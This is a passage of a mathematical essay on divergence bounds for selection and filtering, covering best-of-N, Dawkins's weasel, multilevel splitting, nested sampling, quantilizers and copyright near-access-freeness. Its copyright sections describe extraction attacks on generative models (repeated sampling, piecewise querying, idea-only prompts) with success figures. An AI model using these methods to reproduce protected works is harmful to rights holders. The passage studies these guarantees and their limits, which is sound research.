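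The half-pass filter followed by best-of-10 has a max-divergence of log 20. Suppose an editing model then revises each answer, and that running it on unfiltered answers would make no text more than three times as likely as it is under the base model. The revised answers then have a max-divergence of at most log 60, or 4.09 nats. If the editor instead translates every answer into French, the editor's term in the bound is infinite, because the English base model never produces those texts. Translations of unfiltered answers are then a better reference, and the bound relative to them is still log 20.

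An alteration should be tested on base candidates, unlike a hard filter, whose pass rate had to be measured on the survivors. Comparing an alteration's output with its own input can be badly misleading. If selection has left a single text, any random change produces texts that had probability zero before it, so the max-divergence from input to output is infinite even when the change adds nothing to the total.

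The procedure has to be fixed before anyone looks at the candidate. For example, shifting each character of a uniformly random 28-character string over 27 symbols by its own fixed number of places around the alphabet leaves the distribution uniform. But someone who sees the string first can pick shifts that turn it into any 28-character phrase. Choosing among M neutral alterations adds at most log M to the divergence, for the same reason as choosing among M finished pipelines. There are 27^28 sets of shifts, so the bound is 92.3 nats, which is exactly the divergence of a fixed phrase from the uniform distribution.

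### Dawkins's weasel

The biologist Richard Dawkins used strings of this kind in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how cumulative selection differs from pure chance. His program starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", and repeats. The phrase has 28 characters, each drawn from 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), so a program that always outputs it is 28 · log₂ 27 = 133.1 bits from the uniform distribution.

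If a copying error replaces a character with one drawn uniformly from the 27, a uniformly random string stays uniformly random, so mutation adds no divergence. Choosing one of 100 offspring adds at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. This bound holds even though offspring of the same parent resemble one another, because it doesn't require them to be independent.

After 20 generations the bound is 132.9 bits, which limits the probability of reaching the target to at most 84%. Reaching it with certainty therefore takes at least 21 generations, whatever the mutation rate or selection rule.

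Dawkins's three runs took 43, 64 and 41 generations, as Elsberry recounts in *The “Weasel” Saga*. Dawkins gave neither the number of offspring nor the mutation rate, so 100 offspring is only an assumption. By the bound, the chance of matching the phrase within 41 generations with eight offspring is at most about one in a thousand, so he almost certainly used more.

Real runs fall well short of the bound because mutation destroys matches as well as creating them. Elsberry's version has 250 offspring and redraws each character with probability 1/27. The bound allows it to finish in 17 generations, but the run he prints took 41. When the parent has 27 correct characters, a given offspring keeps them all and corrects the last one with probability about 0.0005, so 250 offspring complete the phrase in only 12% of generations. A population consisting entirely of the target would drop from 133.1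 to 131.7 bits of max-divergence after one round of copying. At a mutation rate of 1, every generation starts again from the uniform distribution, and no divergence accumulates.

Still, that run examined only 10,250 strings, whereas independent random strings would have needed about 10^40 on average. The previous section's lower bound on draws assumed that every candidate is a fresh draw from the base, but mutation produces candidates near the survivors. Mutation adds no divergence itself, but it lets selection reach the same divergence with far fewer candidates.

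A biased mutation does add to the bound. Suppose mutation redraws each character with probability 1/27 and picks E twice as often as any other symbol. One round applied to uniformly random strings makes the string of 28 E's 2.58 times as likely, which adds 1.37 bits to the bound per generation, or 56 bits over 41 generations. A better bound uses the distribution that this mutation leaves unchanged, in which E has probability 2/28 and every other symbol 1/28. Switching to this reference at the start and back to the uniform distribution at the end adds 28 bits in total, regardless of the number of generations.

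*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) reports a similar accounting in population genetics. Kimura equated Haldane's "cost of natural selection", the number of selective deaths needed to establish a gene variant, with the information gained by establishing it. According to the paper, this relation holds for asexual populations but fails with recombination. The divergence bound also needs changing if each offspring combines two parents, because two independently selected parents can each contribute their full divergence.

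### Discarding the worst candidate

A fixed hard filter costs log(1/p), but designers often don't know p, and a threshold chosen in advance may let nothing through. Engineers who simulate rare failures have the same difficulty. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* avoids it by letting the current candidates set each threshold. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a version that begins with N independent base candidates and a target score a. The algorithm finds the candidate with the lowest score, discards it, and replaces it with a new draw from the base distribution restricted to scores above the discarded one. It repeats this until all N candidates score at least a. If it made J replacements, its estimate of the probability p that a base candidate scores at least a is

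(1 − 1/N)^J.

Each discard removes one of the N candidates, which suggests a factor of 1 − 1/N. The estimate is in fact exactly right on average. To see why, let a candidate's height h be the negative log of the fraction of the base distribution that scores at least as high. A hard filter at height h produces a distribution that diverges from the base by h nats, and the target is at height log(1/p). If scores are continuous, a random base candidate is higher than s with probability e^(−s), so its height is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The lowest of N candidates is higher than s with probability e^(−Ns), so the first threshold has a mean height of 1/N.

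Exponential variables have no memory. If we know only that a candidate is above the threshold, its remaining height above the threshold is again exponential with mean 1. The replacement's is too, so after each discard the situation is the same as at the start, only higher up. The threshold climbs in independent exponential steps with mean 1/N, and the number of steps below log(1/p) has a Poisson distribution with mean N · log(1/p). For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of z^J is e^(λ(z−1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N gives

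e^(−λ/N) = e^(−log(1/p)) = p.

According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), work from 2011 first proved that the estimate is unbiased for one replacement at a time. Bréhier and colleagues prove that it remains unbiased if the algorithm discards any fixed number k at each step, with a small correction at the end.

The final candidates are independent draws from the base distribution restricted to scores of at least a. Each one's distribution therefore has a divergence of exactly log(1/p) from the base distribution, whatever the intermediate thresholds were.

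### The error in a measured cost

The negative log of the estimated probability, J · log(N/(N−1)), estimates log(1/p). For p = 10^(−6) and N = 100, J averages 1,382, and the result is 13.9 nats, give or take 0.37, compared with a true value of 13.8. The result is slightly high on average because taking the logarithm of an unbiased probability estimate introduces bias. Bréhier and colleagues note that J/N estimates log(1/p) without bias, with a variance of log(1/p)/N.

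| Candidates N | Average replacements | Average measured cost | Standard error | Same error as a factor in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,382 | 13.885 | 0.374 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 13,816 | 13.822 | 0.118 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 138,155 | 13.816 | 0.037 | 1.04 |

A bound based on a measured divergence should allow for this error. After 1,382 replacements with 100 candidates, the 99% upper confidence limit on the true divergence is 14.7 nats. Counts from separate runs can be added, because a sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson. *Moving Particles* (2014) combines K runs of N candidates each by adding their replacements and using KN in place of N, so ten runs of 100 candidates are as accurate as one run of 1,000.

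Estimating pass rates by counting introduces a similar error in ordinary pipelines. If a filter passes about 100 of 1,000 incoming candidates, the log of its pass rate has a standard error of 0.095 nats. Errors from separate samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so six such filters in sequence give a total divergence bound of 13.8 nats, with a standard error of 0.23 nats.

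Direct simulation is far less efficient than splitting for rare events. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million base draws with direct simulation and about 20,600 with splitting, if exact replacements are available. Discarding one candidate at a time is most efficient, as Bréhier and colleagues show for large N. Discarding the worse half of 100 candidates reaches one in a million in about 20 rounds and allows replacements to be drawn in parallel, but the error is about 0.45 nats, compared with 0.37 when discarding one at a time.

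A designer who needs a guaranteed bound rather than an estimate can fix the number of discards and let the final score vary. After one discard, a randomly chosen survivor is any given one of the N candidates with probability at most 1/(N−1), up from 1/N, so each discard multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most N/(N−1). After J discards, the max-divergence is at most J · log(N/(N−1)), and the KL divergence is at most J/N. For 1,382 discards among 100 candidates, these bounds are 13.89 and 13.82 nats, with no statistical error.

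### Nested sampling

In 2004, the physicist John Skilling introduced nearly the same algorithm for Bayesian statistics, called *nested sampling*. The base distribution is the prior, which describes a scientist's beliefs about some parameters before seeing the data. The score is the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters. The selected parameters tend to fit the data better, and the target distribution is the posterior.

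*Nested Sampling for physical scientists* (Ashton, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how to use the discarded candidates to calculate the *evidence*, the average likelihood over the prior, which scientists use to compare models. About e^(−i/N) of the prior remains at the i-th discard. Each discarded candidate therefore represents a thin layer of the prior, and multiplying each one's likelihood by the size of its layer, then adding the results, gives the average.

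The share of the prior that survives one discard has the same distribution as the winner's rank in best-of-N. *Sampling Errors in Nested Sampling Parameter Estimation* (2017) gives the logarithm of this share a mean of −1/N and a variance of 1/N². Over J independent discards, the variances add up to J/N².

KL divergence determines how long the calculation takes. If the posterior has a KL divergence of H nats from the prior, the algorithm needs about N · H discards to reach the region where most of the posterior lies, and the log of the evidence has an error of about √(H/N). With H = 50 and N = 500, it needs 25,000 discards and the error is 0.32. To keep the error fixed, N must grow in proportion to H, so the number of discards grows with H². If the parameters are independent under both prior and posterior, their KL divergences add, so doubling the number of similar parameters quadruples the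 discards needed for the same error.

### When replacements are altered copies

All of this assumes exact, independent replacements, which are rarely available. Drawing from the base until a candidate scores above the threshold would produce one, but for p = 10^(−6) and N = 100, this takes about 100 million draws in total, as many as finding 100 such candidates directly. Practitioners instead copy a survivor and alter it with a *Markov chain*, a sequence of small random changes. The chain rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold. It is designed so that if the survivor follows the base distribution restricted to scores above the threshold, the altered copy does too.

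In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how often a prompt makes a language model write far too much or repeat itself. They turn lists of normally distributed random numbers into prompts, score the responses, and set the next threshold at a fixed quantile of the current scores. Each survivor then starts a chain that changes its numbers slightly and keeps the new prompt only if the response still passes. If the quantile keeps a tenth of the samples, and 30 of 100 exceed the final threshold after two completed levels, the estimate is 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.003, or 5.8 nats (−ln 0.003). They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and should not be read as rates in actual use.

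A short chain leaves the replacement similar to the survivor it came from, so N candidates carry less information than N independent ones. If 100 candidates carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the measurement error rises from 0.37 to 0.83 nats, but the usual formula still gives 0.37.

The estimate can also become biased, because the chain has to respect a threshold set by the current candidates, so the alteration is no longer fixed before those candidates are seen. Bréhier and colleagues note that the bias and the correlations vanish only as the number of chain steps goes to infinity. One repair is to fix the thresholds beforehand, for example by using a trial run and discarding its candidates. Ashton and colleagues describe a variant of nested sampling, based on sequential Monte Carlo, whose evidence estimates are unbiased even with a finite number of chain steps. *Unbiasedness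 of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves unbiasedness for a wide class of splitting methods with adaptive thresholds, but only if the splitting and resampling steps are implemented properly.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless, because every run can be far from the true value even when the average is exact. Suppose every replacement is an exact copy of a random survivor, and the algorithm discards tied candidates together. Then no score ever exceeds the best of the first 100 draws. For p = 10^(−6), about 9,999 runs in 10,000 lose all their candidates and give an estimate of zero. The remaining run had a candidate above the target from the start and gives about 0.01. The average is exactly 10^(−6).

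Missed regions are harder to notice. Suppose 90% of the candidates above the target score belong to a region B that contains only one base candidate in a thousand, and small changes to candidates outside B never lead into it. With 100 starting candidates, nine runs in ten have none in B. Those runs reach the target score only outside B and give a probability estimate of about one in ten million, or 16.1 nats, with a standard error of 0.4 that doesn't reveal the missed region. Ashton and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the algorithm reliably finds only regions holding more than about 1/N of what remains above the current threshold.

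The error affects the output as well as the estimate. An exact filter at the target score would make each surviving outcome a million times as likely. Here the outcomes outside B become about nine million times as likely, because nine runs in ten return only those outcomes. The max-divergence is therefore at least 16.0 nats, so log(1/p) = 13.8 understates it even when p is the true pass rate.

The chain may also preserve the wrong distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how likely a small language model is to have a particular rare token as its top choice for the next token, for probabilities between 10^(−5) and 10^(−9). It applies splitting to the model's internal activations, using a chain that preserves a distribution fitted to those activations, so errors in the fit can bias the estimate. By the bound for alterations,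 if the fitted distribution makes no event more than twice as likely as the true one does, the mismatch can at most double the probability being estimated. Limiting underestimates requires a bound on the max-divergence in the other direction, which is infinite if the fitted distribution excludes activations that occur under the true one.

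## What does an accumulated bound still guarantee about a rare bad outcome?

An accumulated bound can keep a bad outcome from becoming certain only if it is below the outcome's *surprisal*, the negative log of its base probability. An outcome with a base probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, so a pipeline allowed that much divergence could produce it every time. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is the same at every Rényi order from KL divergence to max-divergence, because a hard filter that keeps only the bad outcome has a divergence equal to the surprisal at every order. Below the threshold, however, bounds at different orders give very different amounts of protection.

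### From nats to probabilities

Let A be a set of bad outcomes. If the pipeline's max-divergence is at most D, then

P(A) ≤ e^D · P0(A).

A bound on KL divergence gives only

P(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/P0(A)).

The second bound follows from considering only whether the output lies in A. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence of this yes-or-no answer is at most that of the whole output. If a is the final probability of A, the answer's divergence is at least a · log(1/P0(A)) minus the entropy of a coin with bias a. Since that entropy is at most log 2, rearranging gives the bound.

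The table applies both bounds to a set of outputs with a base probability of one in a million, after several part-by-part stages of best-of-10. The last column gives the true probability of the worst such set. When scores are continuous, that set consists of the outputs with the largest total log-ratios.

| Stages | Max-divergence bound | KL bound | Worst set's true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
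| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.15 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

From the sixth stage on, the max-divergence bound guarantees nothing. The KL bound is much weaker for the first five stages but remains informative until the ninth, because each stage adds less KL divergence than max-divergence. A designer who knows both totals can use whichever bound is smaller.

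Rényi divergences of intermediate order often do better than either. Mironov's version of the inequality is

P(A) ≤ ( e^(D_α) · P0(A) )^((α−1)/α).

For five stages at order 4.5, the total is 9.48 nats and the bound is 3.4%, close to the true 2.9%.

A bound on KL divergence is a poor way to guarantee that an outcome's probability stays very small, since a divergence of only about 0.08 nats can raise a one-in-a-million outcome to 1%. The simple KL formula cannot show that such an outcome stays below 1%, however small the divergence, because its log 2 term alone adds 5% to the bound.

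### Harm over a sequence of quantilized actions

As long as harm is never negative, a single quantilized action multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. Over T quantilized actions in a row, the limit is (1/q)^T, so five actions with q = 0.1 can multiply expected harm by as much as 100,000.

This worst case requires harm that depends on a combination of actions. Suppose an accident at a plant happens only if an operator takes five unusual steps, and a human operator takes each one independently 10% of the time, so the base probability of an accident is one in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied to each action and with a score that favours those steps, causes the accident every time. If each action does separate harm, and earlier actions don't change the expected harm from each one under the base distribution, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution.

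Moderate selection at each action can therefore add up to extreme selection over the whole policy. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each from the top 1% of what a person might do at that point. The max-divergence is 100 · log 100, or 460.5 nats, and a person would choose such actions at every step in one run out of 10^200. Choosing a complete policy from the top 1% of policies gives a max-divergence of only 4.6 nats. To stay within 4.6 nats while choosing one action at a time, the agent could reject only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step.

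One remedy is to quantilize whole policies. The guarantee then covers everything the agent does, and the factor remains 1/q however long the task takes. This need not be much harder to compute than ordinary planning. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent moves between states and collects rewards that depend on its actions. If the process is finite and the unknown harm is a penalty hidden in the rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the policy with the best guarantee. That policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time, or only on the state if future rewards lose value at a constant rate.

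Quantilizing whole policies does not help with tasks that people almost never accomplish. If a person following the base distribution would cure a disease once in a million attempts, any procedure that guarantees a cure has a divergence of at least 13.8 nats from that distribution. A bound loose enough to allow this also allows any equally rare disaster to become certain. Chains of moderate actions might still be safer than outright maximization for some other reason, but the divergence bound is not evidence that they are.

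Removing the highest-scoring actions makes the worst-case bound slightly worse. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles has a divergence of log(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for sampling from the whole top tenth. Removing those actions still helps if a designer has reason to think that the dangerous ones are at the extreme top. Always taking the single action at the 99th percentile gives a much larger divergence, 20.7 nats if that action has a base probability of one in a billion.

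### Copyright and near access-freeness

Researchers have tested these guarantees most directly on copyrighted text and images. To prove copying in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues express access as a divergence bound. Under the max-divergence version of their definition, a model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution has a max-divergence of at most k from that of a safe model that never saw the work. The model is then at most e^k times as likely as the safe model to copy the work.

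The safe model can reproduce a long work only by accident, so its probability of doing so should fall exponentially with the work's length. But if a prompt contains the text and asks for a copy, the safe model will also comply, so the bound still holds but does not prevent the copying. Vyas and colleagues accept this result because people don't blame a word processor when a user pastes protected text into it.

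Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Their solution is to split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If every protected work appears in only one half, one of the two models is safe for it. Let q1 and q2 be their output distributions. The combined model gives each output y the probability

min( q1(y), q2(y) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is never more than 1/Z times either model's probability, so the max-divergence is at most log(1/Z). Suppose each model recites its own memorized text half the time and otherwise follows a distribution they share, which never produces either text. Then Z is 1/2, and the combined model never produces the memorized texts. Its max-divergence from each original model is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

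### A filter with two costs

Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter for a model p that has seen everything. It draws an output y from p and accepts it if log(p(y)/q(y)) is at most κ for every safe model q. Otherwise it draws again. Let ν be the fraction of draws it accepts. For an accepted output, the log-ratio between the filtered model and q has two parts:

log( 1/ν ) + log( p(y)/q(y) ) ≤ log(1/ν) + κ.

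The first part of the sum is the divergence that a hard filter with pass rate ν adds. The second is the distance from the safe model to p, which the filter caps at κ on every output it accepts. The sum is finite even if the unfiltered model's max-divergence from q is infinite, because the filter removes the outputs that make it infinite.

Their image experiment added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of small photographs. The filter used a threshold of 500 bits and accepted 96.5% of outputs, so log(1/ν) added only 0.05 bits to the bound. None of 2,000 filtered images was a copy. The bound lets filtering raise an image's probability by a factor of about 2^500, but the safe model gives a typical image a probability of around 2^(−7,680), if it fits the data about as well as the best published models. The probability of reproducing a protected picture exactly is then below 2^(−7,000).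 This estimate doesn't cover near copies, which have a higher base probability.

Lowering κ doesn't always lower the total, because fewer outputs pass. If reducing κ from 3 nats to 1 cuts the pass rate from 90% to 10%, the total rises from 3.11 to 3.30 nats. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, saw the same effect in a small model that predicts the next word in posts from a programming forum. With a threshold of 1, most totals were still above 1. They also object that the definition leaves the choice of safe model open, so a defendant with more resources could train a safe model closer to the disputed one and report a smaller divergence.

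### Many outputs, and prompts made from ideas

The guarantee covers one output at a time. If each of m outputs copies a work with probability at most r, the probability that at least one does is at most m · r. A cap of one in a million per output therefore allows up to a 1% chance of at least one copy over 10,000 outputs. A user who keeps the output closest to a protected work is selecting from m pipeline outputs, which adds log m to the divergence bound.

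*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) describes an attack of this kind by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model. Repeated sampling raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompts were the pictures' original captions, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were written for the attack. By the bound above, the first increase takes at least 35 outputs. The attacked filter accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed κ, so the theorem of Vyas and colleagues doesn't directly apply to it.

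A user can also copy a work piece by piece, even if no single output resembles it. Cohen proves this with a model whose safe counterpart produces random bits. When a user asks about position x, the model returns the next k bits of its training data from that position. Each answer is at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, so the model is k-near access-free, with k in bits. With k = 10, a user recovers a million bits of training data in 100,000 questions. The bounds for those questions add up to a million bits, which equals the surprisal of the recovered data under random guessing, so the summed bound is correct but no longer rules out any outcome.

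A tiny k only slows the user down. At k = 0.01 bits, the model can return the right bit with probability 50.35% instead of 50%. Querying each position about 760,000 times and taking the majority answer still recovers all million bits with 99% probability.

Cohen's other argument needs only one prompt. Copyright protects a work's wording but not its ideas, so a prompt that describes only the ideas contains nothing protected. Suppose the training procedure builds a lookup table from ideas to works. Given a description of a work's ideas, the model trained on the half of the data containing that work outputs it with probability 1. The other model almost always outputs something else, but gives the work a tiny nonzero probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every output except the protected work, and dividing by Z makes the combined model output the work every time.

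This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their bound depends on the prompt. If the other model gives the work a probability of e^(−200), then Z is also e^(−200) and the bound is 200 nats, exactly the work's surprisal. A cap that held for every prompt would exclude this case, but the method doesn't enforce one. Cohen's theorem uses an artificial lookup table, so it shows that the definition permits this behavior but not how often real models behave this way.

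Cohen proposes training with differential privacy instead. Everything a user later does with the model is processing of a private result, so the guarantee covers any number of prompts. It requires that no protected work influence more than one training item. Suppose a careful user would copy a given work with probability at most β if the model had never seen it. With N protected works behind the training data, the probability of copying any work is then at most

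(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The factor N comes from adding up the risks for all N works. With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. Users can't measure their own β. Cohen considers such clean training data realistic only for tens of thousands of items, which is enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a large one from scratch.

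### Budgets per token and budgets per choice

Many systems limit divergence at each token, so the total grows with the length of the answer. Chen and colleagues measured roughly linear growth in a language model fine-tuned on medical abstracts. A work's surprisal also grows with its length, so the guarantee depends on which grows faster. In one text experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the average max-divergence per token was 7% of the average entropy per token. If those averages held throughout a text, the probability of copying it would fall exponentially with its length.

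A short protected passage is harder to guard inside a long answer, because the total budget grows with the answer's length and the passage's surprisal does not. Vijayavallabh examined this for anchored decoding, which shifts a safe model towards a stronger one within a per-token KL budget. The main tests used a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained only on openly licensed text. On 758 protected passages from 16 novels, the safe model's median surprisal was 3.2 nats per token, or 159.8 nats for a 50-token passage.

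Alternatively, a system can draw n complete answers from the safe model and serve one of them, which keeps the max-divergence within log n regardless of answer length. The table applies the two kinds of bound to a median 50-token passage at the start of an answer.

| Length of answer in tokens | KL budget of 0.5 nats per token | KL budget of 3 nats per token | One of 64 complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
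| 50 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 10^(−67.6) |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1 | 10^(−67.6) |
| 200 | 0.63 | 1 | 10^(−67.6) |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 10^(−67.6) |

The anchored decoding paper recommends a budget of 3 nats per token. For answers of up to 200 tokens, that budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages, so it guaranteed nothing about any of them. The guarantee is weak partly because the budget limits KL divergence. If the 100-nat budget for a 200-token answer limited max-divergence instead, the bound on the passage would be about e^(−60) instead of 0.63. But a per-token budget of either kind guarantees nothing once the answer is long enough.

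A budget can still prevent copying when the guarantee is empty. Vijayavallabh trained models to memorize protected passages, used them as the stronger model, and raised the budget until copying began. In nine pairings with safe models, copying began when the budget reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the safe model's surprisal per token. The guarantee for a 50-token passage had already become empty at 0.08 to 0.17 times that surprisal.

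Choosing among complete answers also produced no near-verbatim copies in a hostile test on 100 passages, even with 256 draws. The test chose whichever draw had the highest probability under a model that had memorized the passages. That model alone reproduced 39% of the words on average. Selection cannot fix a safe model that already copies. When Vijayavallabh deliberately contaminated the safe models, choosing among 64 draws multiplied the existing leakage by between 1 and 7, well within the permitted factor of 64.

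Nobody can directly calculate the probability that the safe model produces a near copy, but a copyright holder can estimate it by sampling. If N draws contain no near copy, the probability is below 3/N with 95% confidence, and after selection it is below 3n/N. Certifying that the risk after selection is under 1% takes 19,200 draws for n = 64, but about 300 · e^100 draws for a max-divergence of 100 nats. These bounds apply only to the prompt that the copyright holder tested.

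Repeated questions weaken this guarantee too, because their bounds add up. With 64 draws per question, the total stays below the surprisal of a 50-token passage for only 38 questions. This limit matters if a user assembles the passage from pieces and the scorer favors those pieces. The chance that at least one of 10,000 answers contains the whole passage is still below 10^(−60).

Vijayavallabh tried one way of assembling passages, using a scorer that favoured the right next token at every question. After 50 questions, this attack had reconstructed none of 100 passages, although the bound no longer limited the chance of reconstruction for 88 of them. The safe model's 64 draws included the right token only 12.3% of the time. A better scorer might succeed, so this result doesn't prove safety.

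The stronger guarantee limits how much an answer can improve. In a comparison on 500 ordinary prompts, judged only by language models, choosing among 64 drafts scored reliably better than a single draft from the safe model, by about 10 percentage points. Anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token showed no measurable gain. However, generating the 64 drafts took about 22 times as much computation, and selection did slightly worse when computation was equal.

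Selection also can't supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. Selection answered 19% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 62% for anchored decoding at 20 nats per token. At that budget, anchored decoding just uses the stronger model, and its bound for a 24-token answer is 480 nats. Even a bound of log 64 gives no protection to very short texts. It was at least as large as the surprisal of the correct answer for 35% of the trivia questions.
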